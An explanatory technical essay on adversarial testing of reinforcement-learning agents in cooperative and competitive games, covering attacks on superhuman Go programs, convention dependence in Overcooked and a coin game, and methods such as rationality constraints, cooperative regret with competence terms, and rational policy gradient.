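An agent that adapts to its co-player is designed to depend on the co-player's behaviour. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) gives an example in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. One agent learned to identify its co-player's strategy during an episode and switch to the best response. The experimenters then stopped training that agent and trained new agents against it. The new agents learned to extort it, getting better terms for themselves by exploiting its tendency to adapt.

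### The same weakness in stronger players

Such tricks work not only on the robots but also on Go programs that play far above human level, so they don't depend on a weak victim. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries that won more than 97% of games against the program KataGo at superhuman settings. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, so the weakness can't be an accident of one network's weights. Human experts could learn to carry out the attack too. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a later version still beat a KataGo network from May 2024, although KataGo's developer had by then added positions from earlier attacks to its training data.

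These adversaries do not play Go well. In a game analysed by an expert player on the project's webpage *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary made poor moves from the start, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90%. KataGo then lost to a trap that a human would easily have seen. A companion page, *Human games*, reports that Tony Wang, a novice at Go, convincingly beat the project's strongest adversary. This gives another cycle, in which a novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats top professionals. According to the page, the adversary may have played below its best against Wang, because it chooses its moves with the help of a model of its opponent and it modelled him as a weakened KataGo.

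Recent results from other competitive games are mixed. For the fighting game Street Fighter, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several competitive training algorithms by freezing the policies they produced and training a PPO exploiter against each. Every exploiter eventually won more than half its games, so none of the algorithms had come close to an equilibrium. But these win rates don't show whether the exploiters won through surprise or skill, since an exploiter that had become a better fighter would also have won more than half its games. Telling the two apart requires something like the masking test.

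*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) found the opposite trend in Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. Its agent, Solly, became harder to exploit as self-play continued, as the theory of zero-sum self-play predicts. Attackers earned an average reward of about 1.0 when trained against a Solly with only 10,000 steps of experience, and progressively less against later versions. However, each attacker trained for only a million steps with one algorithm, so the decline may partly reflect attackers' failure to find weaknesses that remained.

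### Opponents share no convention

Gleave and colleagues' games are zero-sum, so they can show only part of how adversarial partners work. The runner has learned to expect certain behaviour from blockers, but a blocker never gained anything by meeting that expectation, so the two share no convention that an adversary could break.

Masking an agent's view of the other agent protects it from being misled by what it sees, but doesn't help when its success depends on matching what the other agent does. For example, a victim that always keeps left in a corridor already ignores the other agent's choice, and an adversary can still make it fail by keeping right.

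Gleave and colleagues note that agents can become tightly coupled to the partners they trained with and then fail against anyone else. They argue that their own victims are not coupled in this way because these victims win against a range of opponents. The argument is weakest for You Shall Not Pass, where the blindfold had its clearest effect, because Bansal and colleagues had released only one pair of agents for that game. The only ordinary blocker available was therefore the one that had trained with the victim.

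The evidence for coupling comes from Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They studied independent reinforcement learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of its environment, and introduced a measure called joint policy correlation. It is an early form of the comparison between self-play and cross-play. A square table holds the average combined return of every pairing. Pairs that trained together lie on the diagonal, with mean $\bar D$, and pairs from runs with different random seeds fill the other cells, with mean $\bar O$. The average proportional loss is

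$$R_-=\frac{\bar D-\bar O}{\bar D}.$$

Lanctot and colleagues measured this loss in grid games where each agent sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. In laser tag, an agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam. The agent that was hit returns to a starting point but loses no points, so the game is not zero-sum. In gathering, agents get a point for each apple they collect. In pathfind, both agents get a point when both have reached their destinations.

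| Game and map | Trained together ($\bar D$) | Trained apart ($\bar O$) | Loss ($R_-$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

(The two averages for the small3 map in fact give a loss of 60.7%, so one of the printed figures is probably a slip.)

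The laser tag agents lost between a third and almost three quarters of their combined score when they met an agent that differed from their training partner only in its random seed and had not been trained to disrupt them. The loss was negligible in pathfind, the only one of the three games in which the agents always score together, so a shared reward does not by itself make agents depend on a convention. Lanctot and colleagues presume that neither gathering nor pathfind requires coordination.

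Losses in laser tag grew with the size of the map, which Lanctot and colleagues attribute to the agents seeing a smaller part of it. This is compatible with the finding that observation makes agents vulnerable, because limiting what an agent sees reduces one risk and increases another. An opponent has less opportunity to mislead an agent that can't see it, but that agent has to assume where others are and what they will do, and a stranger is likely to violate those assumptions.

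### Are cooperative victims easier to exploit?

Czempin and Gleave argue that a victim trained in a zero-sum game should be harder to exploit than one trained in a game where both sides can gain. They reason that zero-sum training punishes trust, while agents trained in games with shared gains may have learned to cooperate in ways an adversary can abuse. Czempin and Gleave give this as a reason to focus on zero-sum games and do not test it.

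A direct test would be to train victims in two versions of the same game and attack both groups with the same budget. Laser tag already exists in two suitable versions, because Czempin and Gleave made Lanctot and colleagues' game zero-sum by subtracting a point from the agent that is hit. In the zero-sum version, adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform victims that had trained for 25 million, but some victims were hard to attack. These results can't be compared with the losses in the table, which measure how agents perform with unfamiliar agents rather than adversaries.

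Later work supports parts of the argument without making that comparison. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the theoretical reason. Cooperation brings no benefit in a two-player zero-sum game, but in a social dilemma, where selfish behaviour benefits each agent but leaves the group worse off, a rational agent will exploit anyone who cooperates unconditionally. Experiments in *Learning to Contest* (2026) fit this account. Its cooperative agents faced free-riders trained to exploit them and did worst against a single free-rider. Coalitions of two or more were easier to withstand because less cooperation remained to exploit.

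The closest evidence on conventions comes from Lauffer and colleagues, who attacked a fixed victim in the cramped kitchen of Overcooked. Their adversary found that the victim's play depended on the two cooks moving around each other clockwise. But an adversary can also lower a victim's score by sabotaging its own play, which would make a simple comparison of scores between cooperative and zero-sum victims misleading. In the same paper's coin-collecting game, an unrestricted adversary reduced every victim's reward to zero by not collecting any coins.

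## When a partner makes the team fail, is it exploitation or sabotage?

In the coin-collecting game of Lauffer and colleagues, both agents earn a reward of 1 if they meet and show coins of the same colour, so an unrestricted adversary can keep any victim's reward at 0 by carrying no coins. The seven victims in the experiment had finished training with rewards between 0 and 0.98. The attack gave the same result for a good player as for one that had learned nothing, so it can't show which victims depend on a convention.

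Scores don't distinguish sabotage from exploitation in Overcooked either. Two cooks trained together in the cramped kitchen earn a reward of 240. An unrestricted adversary stands in front of the plate dispenser, so no soup is served and the reward is 0. Another adversary, trained under the restriction described below, exploits the victim's habit of circling clockwise and reduces the reward to 4.6. (The project page of Lauffer and colleagues gives this figure as zero.) As in the corridor, any partner would have failed with the adversary that blocked the dispenser, but a cook that circled counterclockwise should have done well with the one that exploited the clockwise habit.

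### A game with three columns

Lauffer and colleagues isolate the problem in a small common-payoff game. The victim picks a row, the adversary picks a column, and both receive the number in the cell.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Columns C and D reproduce the corridor game, with two conventions that work equally well, A with C and B with D. Column E is equivalent to blocking the corridor, except that both agents lose a point.

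Suppose the victim plays A with probability $p$, and the adversary plays the three columns with probabilities $c$, $d$ and $e$. The shared return and its slope are

$$J=cp+d(1-p)-e,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p}=c-d .$$

An adversary whose only goal is to minimise the victim's return plays E every time. The return is then −1 for every value of $p$, so the slope is zero. The victim's habit has no effect on its return, so training against this adversary would give the victim no incentive to change that habit.

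The adversary also receives −1, although it could have received 1 by playing C with a victim that plays A. This is self-sabotage, caused by a training objective that rewards something other than the adversary's own return in the game.

Their remedy is the rationality constraint. If $O_i$ is the objective that agent $i$ is supposed to pursue, such as minimising the victim's return, the constrained problem is

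$$\max_{\pi_i} O_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \exists\,\pi'_{-i}\ \text{such that}\ \pi_i\in \mathrm{BR}(\pi'_{-i}).$$

The adversary may do as much harm as it can, provided that its policy is a best response to at least one possible partner, real or hypothetical. The condition cannot require that partner to be the victim, because in a common-payoff game a best response to the victim is an ideal teammate.

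Column E fails this test because it always earns −1. Against a partner that plays A with probability $p'$, column C earns $p'$ and column D earns $1-p'$, so at least one of them earns one half or more. Column D passes because it is the best response to a partner that plays B. The constrained adversary therefore chooses D against a victim that always plays A, and the team scores 0. The slope is now −1, so the victim gains by playing B more often.

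If the victim overcorrects and plays B most of the time, the adversary switches to C. With E excluded, the victim is back in the corridor game, where its safest policy is to play A and B with equal probability. This guarantees an expected return of 0.5 against every partner the constraint allows, and loses as much return with a cooperative partner as before.

In a zero-sum game, requiring the adversary to be a best response to some policy changes nothing, because the opponent that hurts the victim most also earns the most against it and is therefore a best response to the victim.

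In mixed-motive games, an adversary can satisfy the rationality constraint and still do itself a great deal of harm, because the constraint only requires its behaviour to be a best response to a hypothetical partner, who may act differently from the actual victim. Lauffer and colleagues analyse a version of chicken in which two drivers approach each other. If both give way, neither gains or loses. If only one gives way, that driver loses 1 and the other earns 1. If both go straight, each loses 10. Going straight is the best response to a driver who gives way, so the constraint permits it, and the constrained and unconstrained adversaries behave identically, forcing the victim to give way every time. But the adversary would still satisfy the constraint if it met a victim that also went straight and both lost 10.

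### Regret and competence

Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, take a different route. They want to train an agent that works well with strangers, and for this they generate partners that are difficult for the agent without being hopeless for everyone. Their measure of difficulty is cooperative regret, the return that a partner reaches with its best response minus the return it reaches with the agent under test. With $\alpha$ for the partner and $\nu$ for the tested agent, as before,

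$$\mathrm{CR}(\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha)=J(\pi_\alpha,\mathrm{BR}(\pi_\alpha))-J(\pi_\alpha,\pi_\nu).$$

In the three-column game, the victim that always plays A has a regret of 0 with a partner that plays C, because it already gets the maximum. With a partner that plays D, its regret is 1, because it earns 0 where another agent could have earned 1. With a partner that plays E, its regret is 0 again, because no agent could have done better than −1. An adversary that maximises regret therefore picks D without needing a rationality constraint. It gains nothing by blocking the task, because that lowers the best possible return along with the victim's.

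But regret does not always steer the adversary away from bad partners. Wang and colleagues give a counterexample in which the tested agent picks the row and its partner picks the column.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 | 1 |
| **B** | 5 | 0 |

If the agent plays A with probability $p$, its regret is 0 with a partner that plays X and $1-p$ with a partner that plays Y. Maximising regret therefore selects Y, even though the best possible return with Y is 1 and every agent gets 5 with X. The regret reflects a real mistake, since the agent should play A when its partner plays Y, but no sensible partner would play Y.

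Wang and colleagues therefore also require competence. A partner is competent if some policy can reach a return of at least $K$ with it:

$$J(\pi_\alpha,\mathrm{BR}(\pi_\alpha))\ \ge\ K .$$

A partner that lowers the agent's return is desirable, they argue, if someone else can do well with that partner. In that case, the partner is using a convention that the agent doesn't know.

A learning algorithm can't easily enforce a hard threshold, so the adversary instead maximises a weighted sum:

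$$\mathrm{CR}(\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha)+\lambda\,J(\pi_\alpha,\mathrm{BR}(\pi_\alpha)).$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes incompetence. In the X and Y game, a partner that plays X scores $5\lambda$ and one that plays Y scores $(1-p)+\lambda$, so X scores higher when $\lambda$ exceeds $(1-p)/4$.

How large $\lambda$ must be in general follows from a short argument. Let $R^{\max}$ be the highest return that any partner reaches with its best response, and $R^{\min}$ the lowest return to which any partner can hold the tested agent. Regret is never negative, so the partner that reaches $R^{\max}$ scores at least $\lambda R^{\max}$ on the objective, and the partner that maximises it must score at least as much. Write $b$ for the return that this maximising partner reaches with its own best response. It scores at most $(b-R^{\min})+\lambda b$. Putting the two together gives

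$$b\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda R^{\max}+R^{\min}}{\lambda+1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda\ \ge\ \frac{K-R^{\min}}{R^{\max}-K}\quad\text{guarantees}\quad b\ge K .$$

For a kitchen where the best possible return is 240 and the worst is 0, requiring partners to be capable of 180 gives

$$\lambda\ \ge\ \frac{180-0}{240-180}=3 .$$

Requiring 120 would lower the weight to 1, and requiring 216 would raise it to 9. As $K$ approaches the maximum, the weight on the necessary guarantee keeps growing, and the partner's difficulty for the agent has less influence on the search.

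$R^{\min}$ is the score that an unrestricted adversary would reach. An experimenter who doesn't know it can safely use the lowest return the game allows, though this gives a larger $\lambda$ than necessary. The guarantee holds only for a partner that truly maximises the objective. Training only approximates that maximum, and Wang and colleagues estimate the best response with a second trained network, so in practice the bound is a guide to setting $\lambda$.

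### Partners that the tests misjudge

The two tests disagree about partners that are good but not optimal. In another of Lauffer and colleagues' matrix games, columns C and D give a reward of 0.9 when matched with the right row and 0 otherwise, while column E gives 1 whatever the victim does.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

Only E is a best response here, so the constrained adversary plays E, the victim scores 1, and the test finds no weakness. Lauffer and colleagues consider this the right result, because a partner that gives up a guaranteed 1 to play C or D is being difficult on purpose.

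But a partner might have learned D in good faith and never discovered E. It would then be a nearly perfect teammate for an agent that plays B, but a victim that always plays A would score 0 with it. With $K$ set at 0.9, this partner counts as competent and the victim's regret is 0.9. The competence test therefore reveals a serious weakness that the rationality constraint misses. It also seems better suited to practical evaluation, since trained agents and people are seldom exactly optimal with anyone. The evaluator can lower $K$ to admit less competent partners, whereas the rationality constraint has no such setting.

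The rationality constraint can also err in the other direction, by excluding too little. The three-column game doesn't show this because only the adversary can ruin the score there. If the row player has a third option, F, that scores −1 in every column, then all three columns are best responses to F, including E. The constraint then excludes nothing, so the adversary may play E even against a victim that plays A.

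Overcooked and the coin game both have this structure, because either agent can stop the team from scoring. If one cook stands in front of the plate dispenser all game, its partner can't raise the score above 0, so standing there too is a best response. Likewise, collecting no coins is a best response to an agent that collects none. Read literally, the constraint therefore allows the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

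In the experiments, however, the constrained adversaries did not simply block. One likely reason is that Lauffer and colleagues' algorithm, rational policy gradient, steers the adversary by letting it learn to score well with a specially trained partner, and it could learn nothing from a partner with whom nobody can score. The algorithm therefore seems to restrict adversaries more than the definition requires. It may also fail to meet the definition, since Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that there is no proof yet that it converges to truly rational policies.

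The definition would be easy to repair by requiring a best response to a partner that tries every option with at least some small probability. Such a partner occasionally plays A or B, so C or D earns strictly more than E. A competence bound would also repair it, because the best return with a permanent blocker is below any reasonable $K$.

### Sabotage where the right partner never goes

Both definitions, as stated so far, evaluate a partner from the start of the game, so they don't rule out a partner that behaves perfectly with the right teammate and sabotages everyone else.

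A five-round game from Wang and colleagues illustrates the problem. In each round, each agent chooses H, T or S. The team scores 1 if both choose H or both choose T, and 0 if one chooses H and the other T. If either agent chooses S, the team scores −1 and the game ends. Both agents remember all earlier rounds.

An honest partner always plays H, while a grim partner plays H until the other agent fails to match it, then switches to S permanently.

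| | Honest partner | Grim partner |
|---|---|---|
| Return with an agent that always plays H | 5 | 5 |
| Return with a victim that always plays T | 0 | −1 |
| The victim's regret, measured from the start | 5 | 6 |
| Best return anyone can reach after one mismatch | 4 | −1 |

The grim partner earns the maximum of 5 with an agent that always plays H, so it satisfies the rationality constraint and is as competent as a partner can be. But it causes more regret than the honest partner, so an adversary that maximises regret prefers it. Raising $\lambda$ does not change this, because the competence term is $5\lambda$ for both partners.

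The extra harm also makes it harder to judge how serious the victim's flaw is. A victim that opens with T and then copies its partner's previous move loses one round with the honest partner and scores 4, so its habit is a minor flaw. With the grim partner it scores −1, and an evaluator might conclude that it cannot coordinate at all.

Game theory has a similar gap between Nash equilibrium and subgame-perfect equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium can rest on threats that would hurt the agent carrying them out, as long as play never reaches the point where it would have to. Subgame perfection rules out such threats by requiring agents to act in their own interest from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches.

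Wang and colleagues build their definition of sabotage around this gap. An objective gives an incentive to sabotage if a partner can score higher on it by becoming incompetent in states that it visits with the tested agent, where "incompetent" means that even the best possible teammate would do badly from there. They apply the word to objectives, not policies, because different objectives can produce the same behaviour. Their example is a robot chef in a kitchen one corridor wide. The robot cooks well, but if anyone comes too close, it stops for the rest of the episode and blocks the way. It might have learned this from an objective that puts safety first, or from one that rewards regret, because the tested agent triggers the stop and a teammate that keeps its distance never does.

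An evaluator who has only the finished policy can't recover the objective it was trained on, but can still measure whether the team's failures depend on the victim's conventions. Once the robot has stopped, nobody can finish a dish, so a later failure is weak evidence about those conventions, whatever the reason for the stop.

ROTATE therefore checks competence during the game as well as at the start. Write $V^*_\alpha(s)$ for the best return that any teammate can reach with partner $\alpha$ from state $s$, and $\mathrm{CR}(s)$ for the tested agent's regret from that state. Let $p_{XP}$ be the distribution of states that the partner visits with the tested agent, and $p_{SP}$ the distribution of states that it visits with its own best response. The partner maximises

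$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{XP}}[\mathrm{CR}(s)]+\mathbb{E}_{p_{SP}}[\mathrm{CR}(s)]+\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{XP}}[V^*_\alpha(s)]+\lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{SP}}[V^*_\alpha(s)].$$

To estimate the $\lambda_1$ term, the algorithm lets the partner play with the tested agent up to a random step, then replaces the tested agent with the best response and records the rest of the game. If the simulator can restart from any saved state, the algorithm can reset to a state from the tested agent's play instead. The best response also trains on these continuations, so that it learns to recover from positions it would never have reached on its own. Measuring regret in states from both kinds of play also discourages handshakes, which are opening signals used to identify policies of the same kind.

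In the five-round game, the best possible return after one mismatch is 4 with the honest partner and −1 with the grim one, and the $\lambda_1$ term penalizes the grim partner for that drop. The $\lambda_2$ term is the same for both, because they act identically with an agent that always plays H. Without the weights, measuring regret in more states is not enough to rank the honest partner above the grim one. If every visited round counts equally and there is no discounting, the regret terms for a victim that always plays T add up to 6.8 for the grim partner and 6 for the honest one. The $\lambda_1$ term adds $2\lambda_1$ for the grim partner and $3\lambda_1$ for the honest one, so the honest partner scores higher once $\lambda_1$ exceeds 0.8.

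Wang and colleagues' experiments on this game found the same pattern. They trained partners with different objectives and recorded how likely each was to play S in each of the game's 341 non-terminal states. Partners that maximised regret from the start of the game, with no competence term, played S with near certainty in more than a third of the states. With a competence weight of 5, the average probability of playing S was still 0.21. Under the per-state objective, the average was zero with $\lambda_1=3$ and $\lambda_2=0$, and 0.08 with $\lambda_1=0$ and $\lambda_2=5$. The game is tiny and its sabotage option is explicit, so these results are better evidence of the mechanism than of how often sabotage would occur elsewhere.

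The per-state version has a theorem of its own. With $\Lambda=\lambda_1+\lambda_2$, the average of $V^*_\alpha(s)$ over a mixture of the two state distributions is at least

$$\frac{\Lambda}{\Lambda+2}R^{\max}+\frac{2}{\Lambda+2}R^{\min},$$

where $R^{\max}$ and $R^{\min}$ are now also averages over visited states. Setting both weights to 3 puts the guarantee three quarters of the way from the lowest value to the highest, the same fraction as $\lambda=3$ gave for the start of the game. But a high average leaves room for a few hopeless states. A partner could still sabotage in situations that arise rarely, and the theorem says nothing about states that neither pairing visits.

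Lauffer and colleagues define a best response by the expected return from the game's starting states, and their appendices do not discuss a partner that sabotages elsewhere. The most relevant part of their method is partner-play, in which the adversary spends a small part of its training trying to score well with the victim, with a weight of 0.1 in Overcooked and 0.15 in the coin game. This is meant to stop the adversary from failing merely because the victim is unfamiliar to it. As a side effect, it gives the adversary some incentive to cooperate in states that only the victim leads to, which should discourage grim behaviour. The weight has to stay small because with too much partner-play the adversary learns to cooperate with the victim and the attack disappears.

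A partner can pass either test and fail the other, even when both tests work as intended. The grim partner is a best response to some teammate but is incompetent after a mismatch. The partner that learned the 0.9 convention is competent throughout but is not a best response to any teammate.

### Why a real attacker may ignore both tests

Lauffer and colleagues define "rational" in terms of the game's rewards, but an attacker's reward may come from outside the game. Someone who takes over a kitchen robot to ruin a restaurant doesn't care whether the soup gets served, so standing in front of the plate dispenser is an easy and effective plan. Wang and colleagues exclude such partners by assumption, since they expect an agent's partners to act in good faith towards the shared task. That is reasonable for teamwork with strangers, but a security evaluation can't assume it.

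Lauffer and colleagues' results show the danger of relying on a constrained test for security. In the coin game, one of their victims kept a reward of about 0.85 against two constrained attacks but scored 0 against the unrestricted adversary. For a designer worried about a hijacked teammate, the score of 0 is the relevant result. The grim partner poses a similar threat but is harder to detect, because it would perform perfectly in any trial with the teammates it was trained to suit.

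The unrestricted test has its own limit, which is that it can't always separate a badly trained agent from an impossible situation. A useful comparison is between the victim's worst case and the best worst case that any policy could secure,

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi_\alpha}U_\nu(\pi,\pi_\alpha)\;-\;\min_{\pi_\alpha}U_\nu(\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha).$$

In the three-column game, the difference is zero for every victim because E holds all of them to −1, so no amount of training would help. Protecting a victim requires a change outside its policy, such as installing a second plate dispenser or removing the partner from the team.

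An agent's policy does affect the worst case when the agent can manage without its partner. In Asymmetric Advantages, one of the Overcooked kitchens, each cook has everything needed to make soup on its own side of a dividing counter, and the cooks share only the pots. Wang and colleagues compared training methods on six tasks, and this was the only one where training against unrestricted, return-minimising partners gave the best results, with an average return of 258.6 against ROTATE's 251.7. Those scores come from ordinary test partners, but the agent's lowest normalised score with any single partner was also higher, at 0.64 against 0.56. In a kitchen where each cook depends on the other for ingredients, the same training did far worse than ROTATE, probably because an agent learns little about cooperation from partners that never allow it.

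## How can a search find the convention an agent relies on?

The rationality constraint is meant to rule out sabotage, but it is hard to enforce because nobody can check a neural network against every partner to which it might be a best response. Lauffer and colleagues avoid this problem with an algorithm called rational policy gradient, which gives the adversary a partner to learn from and trains that partner so that the adversary learns harmful behaviour.

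### A partner that steers the adversary

The algorithm adds a third policy, the manipulator. The adversary plays a separate copy of the game with the manipulator and learns to score as well as it can there, as any cooperative agent would. The manipulator has the hostile objective, but it never meets the victim. It can only do harm by changing its own play, so that the adversary, in learning to work with it, picks up habits that clash with the victim's. With $\pi_M$ for the manipulator, $\pi_\alpha$ for the adversary and $\pi_\nu$ for the victim, the two objectives are

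$$\text{adversary: }\max_{\pi_\alpha}U(\pi_\alpha,\pi_M),\qquad \text{manipulator: }\min_{\pi_M}U_\nu(\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha).$$

In the corridor game, suppose the victim always keeps left. A manipulator that keeps right teaches the adversary to keep right too, so that they can pass each other. The adversary then collides with the victim. If the adversary could also block the corridor, it would have no reason to learn to do so, because blocking scores 0 whatever the manipulator does.

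After training, Lauffer and colleagues discard the manipulator and keep the adversary. The victim stays fixed throughout and only has to play, so the attacker still needs no access to its weights.

### Differentiating through a learning step

The manipulator's objective depends on how the adversary plays with the victim, but the manipulator takes no part in that game. If the adversary's policy stays fixed, the manipulator's play has no effect on the victim's return, so the gradient is zero and the manipulator learns nothing.

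The solution is to look ahead. Before each update of the manipulator, the algorithm makes a temporary copy of the adversary and lets it take a learning step with the manipulator. It then measures how the updated copy does with the victim. Writing $\theta$ for the parameters of each policy and $\eta$ and $\beta$ for learning rates,

$$\theta'_\alpha=\theta_\alpha+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_\alpha}U(\theta_\alpha,\theta_M),\qquad \theta_M\leftarrow\theta_M-\beta\,\nabla_{\theta_M}U_\nu(\theta_\nu,\theta'_\alpha).$$

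Now the manipulator affects the victim's return, because $\theta'_\alpha$ depends on which agent the adversary has just learned from. After the manipulator is updated, the real adversary takes an ordinary learning step with it, and the cycle repeats. This is a form of opponent shaping, in which one agent accounts for how its behaviour will change what another agent learns.

The corridor is simple enough to do by hand. Let the adversary keep left with probability $q$ and the manipulator with probability $m$, against a victim that always keeps left. The adversary's slope with the manipulator is $2m-1$, and the victim's return is just the adversary's probability of keeping left. After one lookahead step that return is

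$$q'=q+\eta(2m-1),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial q'}{\partial m}=2\eta .$$

The slope is positive, so the manipulator lowers the victim's return by keeping left less often. With $q=0.5$, $m=0.6$, $\eta=0.1$ and $\beta=1$, the manipulator's probability of keeping left falls to 0.4, then 0.2, then 0. The adversary's probability falls more slowly, to 0.48, 0.42 and 0.32, and from the seventh round the adversary always keeps right. At every step, the adversary only does what scores better with the manipulator.

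In general, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{\theta_M}U_\nu(\theta_\nu,\theta'_\alpha)=\eta\,\big[\nabla_{\theta_M}\nabla_{\theta_\alpha}U(\theta_\alpha,\theta_M)\big]\,\nabla_{\theta'_\alpha}U_\nu(\theta_\nu,\theta'_\alpha).$$

The factor in brackets is a second derivative that measures how changing the manipulator alters the direction in which the adversary learns. The method therefore needs higher-order gradients, while most reinforcement learning needs only first-order ones.

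Estimating this factor is the hard part. In a real game nobody can write down $U$ as a formula, so the algorithm has to work from recorded episodes. The standard estimate of the adversary's gradient multiplies the reward $R$ by the gradient of $\log\pi_\alpha(a_\alpha)$, the log-probability of the action that the adversary took. The manipulator's parameters appear nowhere in that expression. They influenced the reward, but in the recording the reward is only a number, so software that differentiates the expression with respect to the manipulator returns zero. For a one-round game the correct value is

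$$\frac{\partial^2U}{\partial q\,\partial m}=\mathbb{E}\Big[R\;\frac{\partial\log\pi_\alpha(a_\alpha)}{\partial q}\;\frac{\partial\log\pi_M(a_M)}{\partial m}\Big],$$

which comes to 2 in the corridor, as it should.

Lauffer and colleagues recover the missing factor with an existing estimator, Loaded DiCE. It multiplies each reward by

$$\exp\big(\tau-\bot(\tau)\big),$$

where $\tau$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the actions that led up to the reward, including the manipulator's, and $\bot$ tells the software to treat its contents as a constant. The expression always equals 1, so it leaves the reward unchanged. Its derivative is not zero, however, and differentiating it repeatedly produces the terms that the standard estimate leaves out.

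These estimates are noisy, and the experiments needed large batches to keep learning stable. Lauffer and colleagues also used a plain actor-critic algorithm instead of the more common PPO, because PPO clips large updates, which might interfere with the higher-order gradients. The manipulator often needed a much higher learning rate than the adversary, five times as high in Overcooked and 80 times as high in the coin game. According to the earlier preprint, badly chosen settings could make the manipulator's policy collapse and earn very little reward, and an adversary has little to learn from such a partner.

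The lookahead can also cover several learning steps. This matters most when the victim is learning too, because a manipulator with a short lookahead chases the victim back and forth between two habits. In the three-column game, enough lookahead steps made the victim settle on its safest policy, the equal mixture of rows A and B. Raising the learning rate in the lookahead has a similar effect to adding a step and takes less computation.

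### Keeping the adversary familiar with its victim

An adversary that trained only with the manipulator might act nearly at random in situations that only the victim's moves produce. The manipulator could then lower the victim's return without finding any convention, by keeping the adversary from learning how to act in those situations.

Partner-play, the small share of training that the adversary spends with its victim, closes this loophole. The adversary's full objective is

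$$(1-\epsilon)\,U(\pi_\alpha,\pi_M)+\epsilon\,U(\pi_\alpha,\pi_\nu),$$

with a small weight $\epsilon$. In the corridor, with a manipulator that always keeps right and a victim that always keeps left, the adversary's slope is $-(1-\epsilon)+\epsilon=2\epsilon-1$. The adversary still learns to keep right as long as $\epsilon$ is below one half. Larger games seem to leave less room, and Lauffer and colleagues worked with weights between 0.05 and 0.2.

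### The cook that walks the other way

In the clearest result of this search, a cook that moves counterclockwise around Overcooked's cramped kitchen cut the score of a victim trained by self-play from its normal 240 to 4.6.

In a video of the two habits clashing, the cooks meet and each keeps going as if the other were about to step aside. Neither does, so the cooking stops.

This adversary is a legitimate partner because of how it learned. It got reward for making soup with the manipulator and, through partner-play, a little more for making soup with the victim, but never for the victim's failure. A well-meaning stranger might easily have the same habit. A direct check would be to freeze the adversary and train a new cook with it. If the pair scored close to 240, the adversary would pass the competence test as well.

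The adversary is no more flexible than its victim, though. Either cook could have avoided the low score by giving way, and if we swapped their roles, the same video would show a clockwise adversary defeating a counterclockwise victim. The search found a convention that clashes with the victim's, so the low score reflects the rigidity of both agents.

Ordinary cross-play might well have missed this. Lauffer and colleagues report that self-play cooks from different seeds often settled on the same strategy in this kitchen, and so worked well together. An evaluator who paired them would have concluded that the victim works well with unfamiliar partners. The kitchen does not force a cook to depend on one direction, since agents from the diversity version of the algorithm reached 240 there even with partners trained to differ from them.

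The search is unreliable, however. According to the earlier preprint, it found a weakness with only two of five random seeds, reaching scores of 4.6 and 15.1. The published paper includes only the better result. Someone who ran the attack once would probably have found nothing and might have called the cook robust.

### Seven victims and three attacks

To compare victims, Lauffer and colleagues used the coin game, a modified version of the STORM environment. Agents move around a grid collecting green and red coins, and each agent sees only a 5 × 5 area in front of it. When they meet, the game randomly selects one of the coins each agent has collected for it to show. Because only matching colours earn a reward, collecting green and collecting red are two conventions of equal value.

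For this experiment, Lauffer and colleagues removed the partner's position from each agent's observations. In the ordinary game, some agents observed that their partner had taken the other colour and switched to match it. Without that information, a victim has to rely much more on what it expects its partner to do.

They trained seven victims, one by self-play and six by three adversarial methods, each with and without manipulators. The first method trains the victim against an adversary that minimises the victim's return, the second against an adversary that maximises the victim's regret, and the third trains a pair of policies to do badly with each other. They then froze each victim and attacked it in three ways. The unrestricted attack minimises the victim's return, and the rational return attack does the same through a manipulator, as in Overcooked.

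The rational regret attack adds a helper, $\pi_h$, which trains to score well with the adversary. The manipulator then maximises the difference between the helper's result and the victim's:

$$\max_{\pi_M}\;U_\nu(\pi_\alpha,\pi_h)-U_\nu(\pi_\alpha,\pi_\nu).$$

The helper stands in for the best response in the definition of cooperative regret.

| How the victim trained | Reward in training | Unrestricted attack | Rational return attack | Rational regret attack |
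|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Diversity, with manipulators | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Diversity, without | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Return-minimising adversary, with manipulator | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Return-minimising adversary, without | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regret-maximising adversary, with manipulator | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Regret-maximising adversary, without | 0.13 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

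The self-play victim kept a score of 0.96, almost its full score, under the rational return attack, so an evaluator who ran only that attack would have passed it. The regret attack cut the same frozen policy's score to 0.16. The policy depended on one colour in both tests, but only the regret attack found that dependence.

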